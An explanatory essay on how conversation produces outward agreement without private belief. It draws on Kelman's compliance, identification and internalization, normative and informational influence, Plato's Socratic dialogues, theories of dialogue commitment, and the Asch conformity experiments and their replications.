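# Compliance without belief: how conversation produces outward agreement without inward assent

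## What it means to agree without believing

People can agree with something in conversation without believing it. Suppose a woman's brother-in-law spends most of dinner arguing that she should take her savings out of the bank and buy gold. She follows the argument and thinks it is wrong, but she wants to go home. "You're probably right," she says. "I'll look into it." He drops the subject, and her savings stay in the bank. Social psychologists call this compliance, which means saying or doing what another person wants without believing that it is right or true. If she had come to believe that gold was the safer place for her money, and still believed it when nobody was watching, they would call it private acceptance.

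People can agree in the same words whether or not they believe what they are saying, which makes the subject difficult. A police officer who obtains a confession cannot tell from the confession alone whether the suspect believes it. A company that measures how persuasive its chatbot is by asking users whether they now agree has the same problem.

The word "compliance" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The encyclopedia entry *Compliance and Conformity* defines it by motive, as going along in one's behavior to gain rewards or avoid punishments. It adds that, because a person can go along without believing, writers often use the word for any conformity that is only public. The motive and the lack of belief usually occur together, but not always. An employee who praises the boss's plan to keep his job may also think the plan is good. He has complied only in the first sense, and the second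 is the one that matters for agreement without belief.

### Kelman's three processes

The standard vocabulary comes from *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961), by the social psychologist Herbert Kelman. He had at first distinguished only public conformity from private acceptance, and his 1953 experiment with schoolchildren supported that division. Then he read accounts of ideological converts and of prisoners who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China, and these people fitted neither category. Their beliefs had changed, so they were doing more than conforming, but the new beliefs were isolated from the rest of their values and needed constant outside support. Kelman therefore distinguished three processes: compliance, identification and internalization.

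In compliance, a person goes along with someone else to get a favorable reaction. They may want a specific reward, such as keeping a government job by voicing only "correct" opinions, or they may want approval in general, like the people Kelman mentions who compulsively try to say the expected thing to everyone they meet. The influencer has power because they can supply or withhold something the person needs, which Kelman called means control. They typically use this power to narrow the choices until only one response seems permitted. The person expresses the adopted view when the influencer is watching or is likely to find out, and drops it once it no longer brings the reward they wanted.

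In identification, a person takes on a view to keep up a relationship that forms part of how they see themselves. They may want to be like the other person, as an apprentice copies a master, or to fulfil their own role opposite that person, as a patient does with a doctor. The influencer's power comes from what Kelman called attractiveness, which means that the person especially wants the relationship to continue and has little to do with whether the influencer is likable. Unlike in compliance, the person expresses the view whether or not anyone is watching, as long as they have the relationship in mind. They believe it, but the belief stays tied to its source, and in extreme cases, Kelman wrote, it functions "almost like a foreign body within the person."

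Internalization occurs when the content of a view fits the person's own values. The influencer's power comes from credibility, which can rest on being likely to know the truth or on being likely to tell it. The person expresses an internalized view whenever the issue makes those values relevant, with or without the influencer. People also tend to modify a view as they internalize it, for example by adapting an expert's advice to their own circumstances. Kelman pointed out that internalization need not be rational. An authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they suit a paranoid view of the world has internalized them just as much as a patient who has weighed up a treatment.

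The woman at dinner could have agreed in any of the three ways. If her brother-in-law was about to lend her the deposit on a house, she might praise gold only in front of him. If she saw herself as his pupil in money matters, she might sincerely recommend gold to a friend while she thought of herself that way, but lose interest after a family quarrel. If he had touched on an existing worry about inflation, she might think of gold whenever she checked her bank balance, and eventually buy half as much as he suggested, from a different dealer.

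Kelman described the three processes as pure types that usually occur mixed, with one predominating. A person can say yes partly to please the other person and partly because the argument was good.

### The 1958 experiment

Kelman's scheme has a practical advantage over a list of motives because it predicts when the new view will appear under each process. Kelman tested that prediction experimentally in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) and described the experiment again in a retrospective, *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006).

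Black college freshmen each heard one of four tape-recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The interviews differed in the speaker's source of power. One speaker came across as high in means control, another as high in attractiveness and another as high in credibility, while the control speaker was low in all three. The students then gave their attitudes on three questionnaires. They filled out one with the speaker in mind and under the speaker's surveillance, and another with the speaker in mind but knowing the speaker would not see their answers. For the last, Kelman removed both the surveillance and any reminder of the speaker.

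The results followed the pattern he had predicted:

| The speaker's power | Watched, speaker in mind | Not watched, speaker in mind | Not watched, speaker not in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means control | Change appears | No change | No change |
| Attractiveness | Change appears | Change appears | No change |
| Credibility | Change appears | Change appears | Change appears |

Any single column of this table is ambiguous. All three groups appear persuaded under surveillance, so an experimenter who measured only then would have counted the compliant students as converts. Without surveillance, the compliant students no longer appear persuaded, but identification and internalization still look the same. The last questionnaire separates those two, but it can't distinguish a student who complied from one whom the speaker never influenced, because neither would show any change on it. Only the compliant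 student's earlier agreement under surveillance distinguishes them. The process is identified by the conditions under which agreement holds or disappears, so a researcher needs at least two measurements, taken under different conditions, to identify compliance.

It is less clear how far the result applies to conversation. The retrospective gives the direction of the differences but not their size. The comparison is also between groups, and a few students who heard the speaker with means control may well have found the argument convincing. More importantly, the students listened to a tape and could not reply. Kelman built the model for a single, one-way message, but thought it could readily apply to any episode in which one person influences another. He knew that people in real interactions influence each other, but he treated one as the source and the other as the target for the sake of analysis.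 This considerably simplifies an argument over dinner, where each side adjusts to the other.

In a second experiment, from 1960, participants heard a recorded message in favor of a new science education program. For some, Kelman added information linking support for the program to groups they looked up to and opposition to groups they disliked, which should produce identification. For others, he explained how the program would serve the value of personal responsibility, which should produce internalization. The second group's attitudes depended less on having the speaker in mind. They were also more flexible and complex, and participants extended them more readily to other issues. So an internalized belief differs from a borrowed one in its connections to other beliefs as well as in how long it lasts, and a researcher can look for those connections without asking again whether the person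 agrees.

### Normative and informational influence

Kelman's categories describe what happens to the person who gives way. A pair of terms that is a few years older and at least as common describes the pressure on that person. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard complained that their colleagues used "group influence" for quite different things, and they separated two of them. Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". People feel good when they meet these expectations and alienated when they don't, so this is pressure to agree in order to be liked or to avoid disapproval. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality".

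As a reasonable rule of thumb, normative influence produces compliance and informational influence produces belief. Textbooks come close to treating the two distinctions as one. According to *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from an open textbook of social psychology, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, while normative influence serves the goal of belonging. Deutsch and Gerard themselves observed that people can say things they disbelieve because others believe them, and that a person can take an opponent's view as evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent.

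Kelman pointed out that some researchers had classified influence by its effects, asking whether the change was public or private, and others by its reasons, asking whether the person wanted information or approval. The reason for a change does not determine whether it is public or private. In identification, for example, a person adopts a belief for a social reason, to keep a relationship, but holds it sincerely.

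Evidence can also make a person more confident in a claim without making them believe it. Suppose a hiker is fairly sure that the left-hand path leads to the village, but three strangers tell her to go right. She treats their word as evidence and raises her estimate of the chance that they are correct from one in ten to four in ten. She then says "all right, let's try it", because dusk is some way off and a wrong turn would do little harm. The strangers' influence on her was informational, yet she agreed aloud while still thinking they were probably wrong.

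Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two influences commonly occur together, so finding one does not rule out the other. They also counted the self among the sources of normative pressure. People expect themselves to stand by their own judgments and feel anxious or guilty when they do not. By the same logic, a person who has said yes may keep saying yes when alone because they dislike contradicting themselves, so it is risky to assume that normative pressure ends when the audience leaves.

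A person who misjudges the length of a line may well change their mind after learning that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different answer. Deutsch and Gerard thought one could hardly call this normative influence "except in the most indirect sense." They extended the point to computing machines, which in 1955 meant devices that returned a result. Their argument does not settle the harder case of a program that thanks the user, remembers their name and asks whether they are now convinced.

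### Four tests for telling compliance from belief

Researchers have several ways to identify which kind of agreement they are seeing. Most follow from the conditions Kelman set out, and all can go wrong.

One way to tell compliance from belief is to remove the observer. If a person agrees in front of the influencer and stops agreeing in private, the agreement was probably compliance. The test works only if people believe their answers are private. Deutsch and Gerard separated their participants with partitions, had them answer by pressing buttons, and told each of them that he was "Subject No. 3". They assumed each would realize that the others could not tell who was answering, but questionnaires after the experiment showed that many had not. Removing the observer also does not expose identification, because a person who identifies with the influencer still has the relationship in mind when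 alone. To detect identification, the researcher also has to take the person's mind off the relationship, as Kelman did with his last questionnaire.

Another way to test for belief is to wait and ask again. A person who agreed only to end an awkward conversation no longer needs to agree once it is over, so a view that lasts for weeks is better evidence of belief than one measured on the spot. But people also forget things they sincerely believed, or hear a better argument on the other side, so a view that has faded may still have been sincere. A lasting view does not prove private acceptance either, since a view that rests on identification can last as long as the relationship does.

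A researcher can also look at conduct, especially when it requires some sacrifice and nobody has asked about it. The woman who told her brother-in-law he was probably right did not buy any gold, which is better evidence of her opinion than her reply. The inference would be weaker in many other cases, because people fail to act on their beliefs for many reasons. Kelman acknowledged that a competing value or the demands of the situation will sometimes override an internalized opinion. People also act on things they do not believe, as the hiker did.

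The remaining approach is to measure the inner state by some means other than repeating the same question. Kelman's 1960 experiment did this modestly, by testing whether a new attitude had spread to other issues. Physiological recordings are more ambitious. With a language model, researchers can ask the question outside the shared conversation or read the model's internal activity directly. Subjects find it harder to adjust these measurements to an audience, but researchers must show that the measurements track belief and not something that tends to accompany it, such as attention or unease.

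In an invented example of the simplest test, a hundred people sit through a discussion of a proposal that none of them supported beforehand. When the chair asks each of them in turn, 40 say aloud that they agree. Afterwards everyone fills in an anonymous slip, and 15 still agree. The natural reading is that 15 people came to believe in the proposal and the other 25, five in every eight of those who said yes, complied.

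The slip is the weak point because people know a researcher will read it, even if it is anonymous, and they form ideas about what the researcher hopes to find. Psychologists call the resulting distortion a demand effect. If 5 of the 15 ticked "agree" to be helpful, or because they suspected that someone would recognize their handwriting, then 30 people complied. If instead 5 of the 25 had come round to the proposal but ticked "disagree" to avoid looking like people who follow a crowd, then 20 complied.

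The subtraction is also correct only if all 15 were among the 40. Some people are persuaded but will not admit it in front of the others. If 4 of the 15 had said no aloud, only 11 of the 40 gave the same answer on their slips, and the other 29 complied. To check this, the researcher has to match each slip to a speaker, which means the slips are no longer anonymous. Letting participants choose their own code words gets around this, provided that they trust the code words.

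## Theories of why a conversation can end in agreement but not belief

Plato twice described people losing an argument without changing their minds, long before psychologists began using anonymous slips to study this. In these dialogues, written in the fourth century BC, his teacher Socrates questions people until they run out of replies.

In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus interrupts Socrates' argument that philosophers should rule. He says that nobody can answer Socrates, but listeners feel that he leads them astray "a little at each step" because they are unskilled at question and answer. The small errors add up until all their former opinions seem to be upside down. Adeimantus compares these listeners to weak draughts players whom a better player hems in until they cannot move. He says the listeners likewise run out of replies, though "all the time they are in the right."

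Adeimantus also has evidence from outside the argument. He sees that most people who keep up philosophy past their youth turn out strange or worse, and that even the best of them become useless to their cities. This observation kept listeners unconvinced, and Socrates agrees that it is true, whether or not it refutes him. He offers a parable to explain how philosophers can be useless now and still be the right people to rule.

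The other description is in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates argues with Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian politician, about whether a life of power is a good one. Late in the dialogue Callicles says, "It seems to me, I cannot tell how, that your statement is right," but adds, "I do not quite believe you." Blackson (2023), in *Believing for Practical Reasons in Plato's Gorgias*, notes that the Greek of the second remark can also mean "I am not at all persuaded by you", though most translators prefer the milder version. On either reading, Callicles says that the argument seems right but has not convinced him.

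Socrates says Callicles does not believe him because Callicles loves the Athenian people, an attachment that resembles what Kelman later called identification. He predicts that Callicles will believe him if they go over the same questions more often and better. Scholars disagree about why this would persuade him. Blackson cites Terence Irwin's view that Callicles could reasonably suspect a trick on a first hearing, and that repetition would show him there was none. Blackson instead attributes Callicles' resistance to wishful thinking. On his account, Callicles enjoys believing that his life is the good one, and repeated refutation would eventually cause him more pain than the belief gives him pleasure.

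### The rule that speakers must say what they believe

Socrates tries to prevent empty agreement by asking people to answer sincerely. He tells Callicles that speaking "against your own convictions" would disqualify him as a partner in the search for truth, and later begs him not to joke or answer at random.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles repeatedly gives answers for reasons other than belief. He says that pleasure and the good are the same thing because he would contradict himself if he said otherwise. Deutsch and Gerard counted this pressure to stand by one's own position as a normative influence from the self. When Socrates shows that bad people would then be at least as good as good ones, Callicles claims that he was only agreeing in jest. After that, he agrees so that the argument can finish and to please Gorgias, the visiting teacher of rhetoric, who wants to hear the end of it. Eventually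 he refuses to go on, and for a while Socrates has to answer his own questions.

Something similar happens to Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who holds that injustice pays, in Book I of the *Republic* (published online by Perseids with a scholar's notes). Socrates asks him, too, not to answer against his real belief. Later Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes whether he believes what he is saying, and why Socrates doesn't simply test the argument. "No difference," says Socrates, who drops the rule when it suits him. He then leads Thrasymachus, sweating and blushing, to admit that justice is wisdom and injustice is ignorance. Thrasymachus says he has an answer, but it would take a speech and Socrates would object to one. He offers instead to nod along, as people do when old women tell stories. From then on he agrees "to please you", or to avoid annoying the audience. When Socrates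 concludes that injustice never pays better than justice, Thrasymachus tells him to enjoy the conclusion as his entertainment for the festival.

As Thrasymachus complained, a conversation can produce agreement without belief when one person chooses the questions and the other mostly says yes or no. This format leaves no room for an objection that takes five minutes to explain, so someone who has one can either break the rules or assent.

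Gregory Vlastos, whose work shaped the modern debate about Socratic questioning, thought that the sincerity rule did more than keep people honest. According to the survey *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), he held that Socrates claims to prove a person's moral thesis false by a single argument. This is a strong claim, because the person's other answers only contradict the thesis. Donald Davidson made the same point in *Plato's Philosopher*, an essay in the London Review of Books. The method shows that someone has said things that cannot all be true, but not which of them is false, so Callicles could keep his thesis and take back one of his other answers.

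Vlastos suggested that Socrates further assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. Questions can bring out those true beliefs only if the person answers sincerely. Vlastos also thought the sincerity rule made people test their own way of life along with their opinions. On this account, the last part of the argument with Thrasymachus fails to test him, although it may still be a good argument. But even people who sincerely believe each answer they give may still not believe the conclusion.

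### Commitment

Modern theorists of dialogue have mostly stopped asking what the speakers believe. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed studying dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of such a system as "a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues", in which people speak in turn according to rules. Each speaker has a commitment store, a running record of what they have stated or conceded, and the other side can hold the speaker to anything in it.

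Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, stresses that a commitment in this sense is something observers infer from what a person says and does in the exchange, not a state of mind. His example is the question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is fair only if the person being asked has already admitted cheating, whatever either party privately believes.

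Walton developed the theory with Erik Krabbe in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, explains its central distinction, between assertions and concessions. A speaker must defend an assertion if challenged, but can concede a claim, letting the other side use it in an argument, without having to defend it. In Krabbe's example, Olga concedes that an almanac is right about the weather. She may have no evidence for this, and may be taking it on trust because her friend Peter asked her to. Yet if she concedes every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones, she must also concede the conclusion or take back a premise. This applies whether she granted a premise out of good nature or would bet money on it.

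A speaker can take a premise back, but not always freely. Krabbe thinks retraction should be restricted, since concessions would mean very little if people could withdraw them whenever they liked. Some can be withdrawn freely, some only with a reason, and some not at all within the same conversation. If a speaker refuses to concede a point that the other thinks clearly follows from the speaker's position, the other can demand a stricter exchange in which nobody may retract anything. If the challenger wins, the speaker must concede the point. Otherwise the ordinary discussion resumes. These are rules for an idealized discussion, but Martin Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, notes that critical interviews and the cross-examination of witnesses also more or less force people into commitments with sharp questions.

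People can also disagree about what kind of conversation they are having. Walton observes that a commitment in a negotiation is a sacrifice made in the hope of getting something back, not a claim that something is true. The woman who told her brother-in-law that he was probably right about gold was negotiating an end to the conversation, but he thought they were discussing gold and took her reply as her opinion.

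An invented example shows how the record and the belief come apart. Ruth is 76 and drives home from choir practice every Thursday night. Her son Daniel wants her to stop, and over the phone he gets her to agree to three things:

1. Driving at night is riskier for her than it was when she was fifty.
2. People shouldn't take risks that they could avoid.
3. She could avoid this one, because a bus runs from the church hall to her street.

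Daniel concludes that Ruth should stop driving to choir. She can't see anything wrong with this and says "I suppose so", but she still drives to choir on Thursday.

Krabbe's rules require Ruth to accept the conclusion or withdraw a premise, and she works out which to do while the altos rehearse. The first and third premises are true. The second is true if it means that people shouldn't take risks for nothing, which is how she understood it on the phone. But Daniel's conclusion follows only if it means that people should avoid every avoidable risk, whatever they lose by doing so. Nobody lives like that, including Daniel, who rides a motorcycle. For Ruth, avoiding the risk means waiting half an hour in the dark for a bus, and after a few weeks of that she would probably give up choir. She was led astray at one small step, as Adeimantus described, and it took her an hour to find it.

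Sometimes a listener doubts the conclusion even though no single step is bad, because small doubts about the premises add up. Suppose Ruth is 80 percent sure of each of three premises and her doubts about them are independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. With ten premises, each 90 percent certain, the chance is about 35 percent. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason, but the argument alone can't make her more certain than this. The record of commitments doesn't include how sure she was of each premise. Because she said yes to all of them, Daniel is entitled to a yes to the conclusion, even though her confidence fell with each step.

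### Belief and working premises

Ruth could also have agreed to Daniel's conclusion in a more useful way, by deciding to plan her Thursdays around the bus for a month without being convinced that she should. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished this kind of decision from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when considering the matter, whether or not one is willing to act on it or argue from it. "Acceptance" is a policy of using a proposition as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. "Working premise" is a less confusing name for this, since psychologists use "private acceptance" to mean belief. A defense lawyer, for example, can reason from the premise that the client is innocent while suspecting otherwise.

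Cohen argued that acceptance and belief also differ logically. Someone who accepts a set of premises is committed to accepting whatever they see follows from them, but a person can feel that each premise is true without feeling that the conclusion is. A speaker in the Gifford Lectures, a series at Scottish universities, took a slightly different view, that belief does tend to extend to propositions that follow from it. The two positions are compatible if this tendency sometimes fails, and it probably fails most often when the conclusion is unwelcome.

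Cohen also thought that people can choose their working premises but not their beliefs. Suppose you were not born in Portugal, and someone offered you a large sum of money to believe for the next ten minutes that you were. You could say it, and you could plan a holiday as if it were true, but you could not make yourself believe it. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that this is more than a psychological weakness, because a belief is supposed to be true, and a person who knew they had acquired one at will, regardless of its truth, could not go on regarding it as a belief.

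People can influence their beliefs indirectly. Pascal advised those who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to attend Mass and behave like believers until faith came. Blackson gives a more everyday example, of a father whose teenage son is out watching a meteor shower on a cold night. The father would like to believe that his son is dressed warmly, but he can't believe it just by wishing. He can believe it if someone points out that the boy is responsible and that responsible people dress for the weather, provided that he chooses to stop thinking there, before he remembers how teenagers dress.

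If this is right, people can only partly satisfy the request "So do you agree?" Ruth can say yes or agree to a plan as soon as Daniel asks, but she can't form a belief on request, even if she wants to, because what she believes depends on how the matter looks to her when she thinks about it.

Some agreement falls between compliance and belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely endorse a claim whenever they consider it, but whose habits, decisions and spontaneous remarks conflict with it. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe the claim or that they don't. Ruth may have felt that Daniel was right while she was on the phone. If so, she was not strictly complying, since she meant what she said. But Daniel was hoping for a conviction that would also affect what she did on Thursday.

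### Why refusing takes more words than agreeing

Linguists and sociologists have also studied what makes it hard to say no. Harvey Sacks, who founded conversation analysis, the study of recorded everyday talk, argued in a 1973 lecture, published in 1987, that talk is organized to favor answers that agree with the question, and that speakers help each other reach agreement. In one of his examples, someone asks whether a place has a good cook, hears only a pause, and then suggests that the cook is nothing special, so that the other person can agree.

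Anita Pomerantz's *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984) examines how people respond when someone offers an opinion. They usually agree at once and briefly. When they disagree, they tend to wait, begin with "well", agree in part, and give a reason. Conversation analysts call agreement "preferred" because of this pattern, but the term doesn't refer to what the speaker wants, and even someone eager to disagree will usually hesitate first. An exception is when people criticize themselves, which makes agreeing with them awkward.

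A prompt yes is weak evidence of belief, because people ordinarily give one whether or not they believe what they are agreeing to. A lukewarm yes is more informative. Pomerantz found that weakened agreements often come just before disagreements, so when Callicles says "Be it so, if you like", Socrates has some warning of disagreement.

Refusing also gives the other side more to attack. "I suppose so" leaves Ruth with nothing to defend. To refuse, she would have had to bring up the half-hour wait, the friend she drives home and her clean driving record. In Krabbe's terms, each of these points is an assertion that Daniel could ask her to defend.

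Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), explained the cost in goodwill. They proposed that people everywhere care about "face", which has two parts: the wish to be approved of and the wish to be left unimpeded. Disagreement threatens the first. They expressed the weight of any such threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

In Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, the weight of an act that threatens someone's self-image, such as disagreeing with them, is W = D + P + R. D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious a threat their culture considers the act to be. As W increases, speakers soften what they say, and if it is high enough they don't say it at all. Brown and Levinson list token agreement and white lies among the ways to avoid disagreement. W has no units and nobody can calculate it for a real conversation,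 but the theory predicts that an employee will agree insincerely with a manager more often than with a colleague of the same rank.

These accounts describe friendly talk better than open argument. Helga Kotthoff, in *Disagreement and Concession in Disputes* (1993), found that the pattern can reverse once people are openly arguing. They disagree quickly and bluntly, and concede slowly because a fast concession looks like defeat. Plato's Thrasymachus concedes each point to Socrates reluctantly while he is still trying to win, and starts agreeing smoothly only after he has given up on the argument.

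### Whether an unanswered argument obliges belief

One could object that if Ruth can't say what is wrong with Daniel's reasoning, she ought to believe his conclusion, and that she is just being stubborn if she doesn't. No argument can persuade a person who can always say "there must be a mistake somewhere." Krabbe gives this objection some support when he writes that someone who never retracts anything, even under pressure from cogent arguments, would hardly count as a reasonable discussant.

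But Krabbe's rule can be satisfied by either accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise. If Ruth has good independent evidence that the conclusion is false, she also has evidence that at least one premise of a valid argument for it is false, even before she knows which. It may even be reasonable for her to keep all of the premises while rejecting the conclusion. The philosopher David Makinson pointed out in 1965 that a careful author can believe every statement in a book and also believe, knowing that books usually contain errors, that at least one of them is wrong.

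How much an unanswered argument should move someone depends largely on how often they would fail to answer a bad one. Suppose Ruth starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Daniel is right, and that she would find no flaw in 90 percent of arguments like his for true conclusions. If she is good at spotting mistakes, and would miss the flaw in only 10 percent of arguments for false conclusions, then finding no flaw should raise her estimate to about 69 percent. If Daniel is a trial lawyer who can out-argue her on almost anything, and she would miss the flaw 80 percent of the time, her estimate should rise only to about 22 percent. Adeimantus made this point about Socrates, and it applies equally to a chatbot that can make claims faster than its user can check them.

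People may misuse this discount by applying it only to conclusions they dislike. Blackson accepts that someone who sees nothing wrong with an argument can still set it aside, more than once, until there is time to go through it again. But he denies that this is all Callicles was doing. Callicles cites no flaw in the argument, and he had already refused to answer when the questions became uncomfortable, telling Socrates to find someone else. Ruth went back over Daniel's premises unprompted, found the one that had misled her, and could have been convinced if she had found nothing. Before she did that, she could honestly have told Daniel that she had no answer and was not persuaded, though this would have made their phone call longer.

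## Experiments in which a group disagrees with one person

In the best-known experiments on conformity, people went along with a group without hearing any argument. The other members gave the same wrong answer aloud, one after another, before the person's turn came.

### Asch's line experiments

The social psychologist Solomon Asch ran these experiments at three American colleges and described them in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). He seated a group of male students in a classroom and asked them to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the students were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they had agreed to give the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The remaining student sat second from the end, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. Asch had told the others not to argue with him, look straight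 at him or act surprised at his answers.

The task was easy. When 37 other students wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, they got less than 1 percent of these rounds wrong. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group got 36.8 percent wrong. Among them, 29 never went along with the group, 6 always did, and the rest sometimes did.

People often remember Asch's result as more one-sided than it was. Griggs surveyed 20 textbooks, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Sixteen mentioned that about 75 percent of the students yielded at least once, but none mentioned that about 95 percent defied the group at least once. Only one described the interviews Asch held afterwards, which are his best evidence of what the students believed.

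In one variation, the others still spoke aloud but the student wrote his answers down, so the group would not learn them. The error rate usually quoted for this version is 12.5 percent, about a third of the original rate. As with the anonymous slips in the earlier example, the difference suggests that about two thirds of the spoken errors were compliance and a third were sincere.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Asch thought some students might find it hard to appear as dissenters to the experimenter, who would still read their written answers. If so, some of the written errors were compliance too. On the other hand, Asch found that answering publicly made students self-conscious and afraid that something was wrong with them. A student who would have trusted his eyes while writing may have sincerely doubted them when he had to speak, in which case his spoken error was not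 compliance.

### How the students explained themselves

Asch or a colleague interviewed each student immediately after the session. In an earlier report, *Effects of Group Pressure upon the Modification and Distortion of Judgments* (1951), Asch divided the students who had often yielded into three kinds. A very few had apparently come to see the lines as the group described them. Most saw the lines correctly but decided that their own judgment must be at fault. Only the third kind complied without belief. They knew that the group was wrong but repeated its answer because they could not bear to seem different or inferior.

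The interviews in the 1956 report include examples of both doubt and deliberate pretense. One student, who had made eight errors, said "I know the group can't be wrong." Another, with nine, thought that the others had noticed an optical illusion and that his failure to see it was a defect in him. But a student with ten errors gave a reason unrelated to the lines, saying it was "more pleasant to agree than to disagree".

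Some students do not fit easily into any of the three groups. One, who made six errors, eventually felt that the group was wrong but went along because he wasn't certain he was right. Like the hiker who followed the strangers' directions, he treated other people's word as evidence without being convinced by it. He might have given a different answer if he could have said "probably line two."

Doubt was also common among students who resisted. Of the 54 students asked whether the others had made them doubt their own accuracy, 70 percent said yes, though doubt was more common among those who yielded more. Some students who felt very unsure still reported what they saw because they thought it was their duty. One who never yielded said he might have gone along if there had been a hundred people in the room, so his answers alone would have made him seem more confident than he was.

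Asch did not think the students had been entirely frank. Most of the interview took place before he explained the trick, and students often played down their doubts and temptations at first, then admitted them once they knew what had happened. Among those who had made at least three errors, 15 percent denied ever being tempted to answer as the others did, which Asch could explain only as a lack of candor.

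The explanation may have introduced a new distortion. Once a student knew that the others had been acting, he had a reason to say that he had never believed them, because it is less embarrassing to have been polite than to have been fooled about the length of a line. Some people, though, would rather blame their eyesight than admit to saying something they knew was false. The interviews show that both sincere doubt and knowing compliance occurred, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common each was.

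### Anonymity and prior commitment

In a 1955 experiment, Deutsch and Gerard tested how much of Asch's effect would remain if the group could not see who was answering. Students judged lines that were in view and lines they had to remember, and the apparent majority was wrong on 24 rounds. Students who sat face to face with the others went along with the majority on about seven of these rounds. Students behind partitions, who watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices, went along on about six.

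This is a much smaller reduction than Asch got by having people write their answers. One reason may be that many of the students behind partitions did not realize they were anonymous. Another may be that the group would still have seen that somebody disagreed, even if nobody knew who, whereas in Asch's written version it saw no disagreement. Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of the remaining conformity to informational influence. Consistent with this, students made more errors when they had to rely on memory.

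Deutsch and Gerard then told some of the anonymous students that the groups with the fewest errors would win theater tickets. The prize gave these students a reason to report the lines as accurately as possible, but they went along with the majority on more than 12 of the 24 rounds, about twice as often as the other anonymous students. Apparently, sharing a goal made them reluctant to disagree with the group even though nobody could identify them. Or, with a prize at stake, they may have trusted the other three members more than themselves. In either case, anonymity was not enough to make them independent of the group.

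Having students write down their own answer before they saw the others' had a larger effect. In some conditions they wrote it on a sheet they would throw away, and in others they signed the sheet and expected to hand it in. Both procedures greatly reduced errors. Writing on a child's magic pad, which erases when the top sheet is lifted, helped less. The students who threw their sheets away had made no commitment to anyone else, so the pressure to stand by their answers probably came from themselves.

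Commitment can also make people yield more to the group. In Asch's experiment, more than half of the students who ever yielded had done so by the second round in which the group was wrong, and those who yielded early went on to yield most often. Asch suspected that students stuck with whatever they had started doing because they felt bound to be consistent. If he was right, some later errors came less from the group's influence than from the student's own previous answers. Similarly, a student who had written down the right answer might keep disagreeing with the group even after beginning to doubt that answer.

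### Replications and payment for correct answers

Rod Bond and Peter Smith's meta-analysis, *Culture and Conformity* (1996), covered 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task or a similar one. It found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and that conformity tended to be higher in more collectivist countries. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), which reports a new version of the experiment run at the University of Bern, says that participants' average error rate in 44 strict replications from the meta-analysis was 25 percent.

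Franzen and Mader put each of their 210 participants in a room with five confederates, who gave wrong answers in 6 of 10 rounds. Participants who received only a flat fee got 33 percent of those rounds wrong, which is close to Asch's figure. The rate ranged from 10 to 47 percent across rounds. Participants who received an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer got 25 percent wrong.

The payment helps separate compliance from belief. Participants who knew the right answer lost a franc each time they gave the wrong one, while those who sincerely trusted the group had no reason to change their answers. The drop of eight percentage points therefore probably reflects compliance. Belief can't explain all of the remaining 25 percent, because many people would give up a franc to avoid embarrassment in front of five strangers. Franzen and Mader did not ask participants to judge the lines again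 in private, which might have shown how many did so.

Payment can also increase conformity. In a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader describe, people identified suspects and described figures alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. A $20 prize for the most accurate participants roughly halved conformity, to 15 percent, when the task was easy, but raised it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people who could see the answer had been going along out of politeness, while people who couldn't see it were using the others' answers as evidence. The second group would rely on the others more when a mistake cost them money. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment had just 90 participants across four conditions, but it is difficult to explain if all conformity is compliance.

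Franzen and Mader also had their participants answer five political questions after hearing the confederates. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants said the same, but when the confederates said they should not, only 29 percent of participants supported more power for the unions. The average gap across the five questions was 38 points. No participants answered without hearing the group, so the results don't show how far each set of confederates moved them. If 50 percent would have said yes when alone, both sets of confederates had an effect, but if 70 percent would have, almost all of the gap came from people who supported more power for the unions and then said otherwise.

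Another problem with asking about political opinions rather than lines is that participants may have no private opinion for the group to override. They may never have thought about whether the employers' association should have more power. If so, saying yes because everyone else did would be neither compliance nor a change of belief, at least until someone asked them to defend their answer.

In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018), some participants discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38 percent of them changed their opinion. Among those who only read information that contradicted their opinion, 8 percent changed it. The discussion put people under social pressure, but unlike a simple vote, it also let them ask questions and hear replies, so the difference does not measure pressure alone. The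 study had only 58 participants.

### Waiting, discrediting the group and scanning the brain

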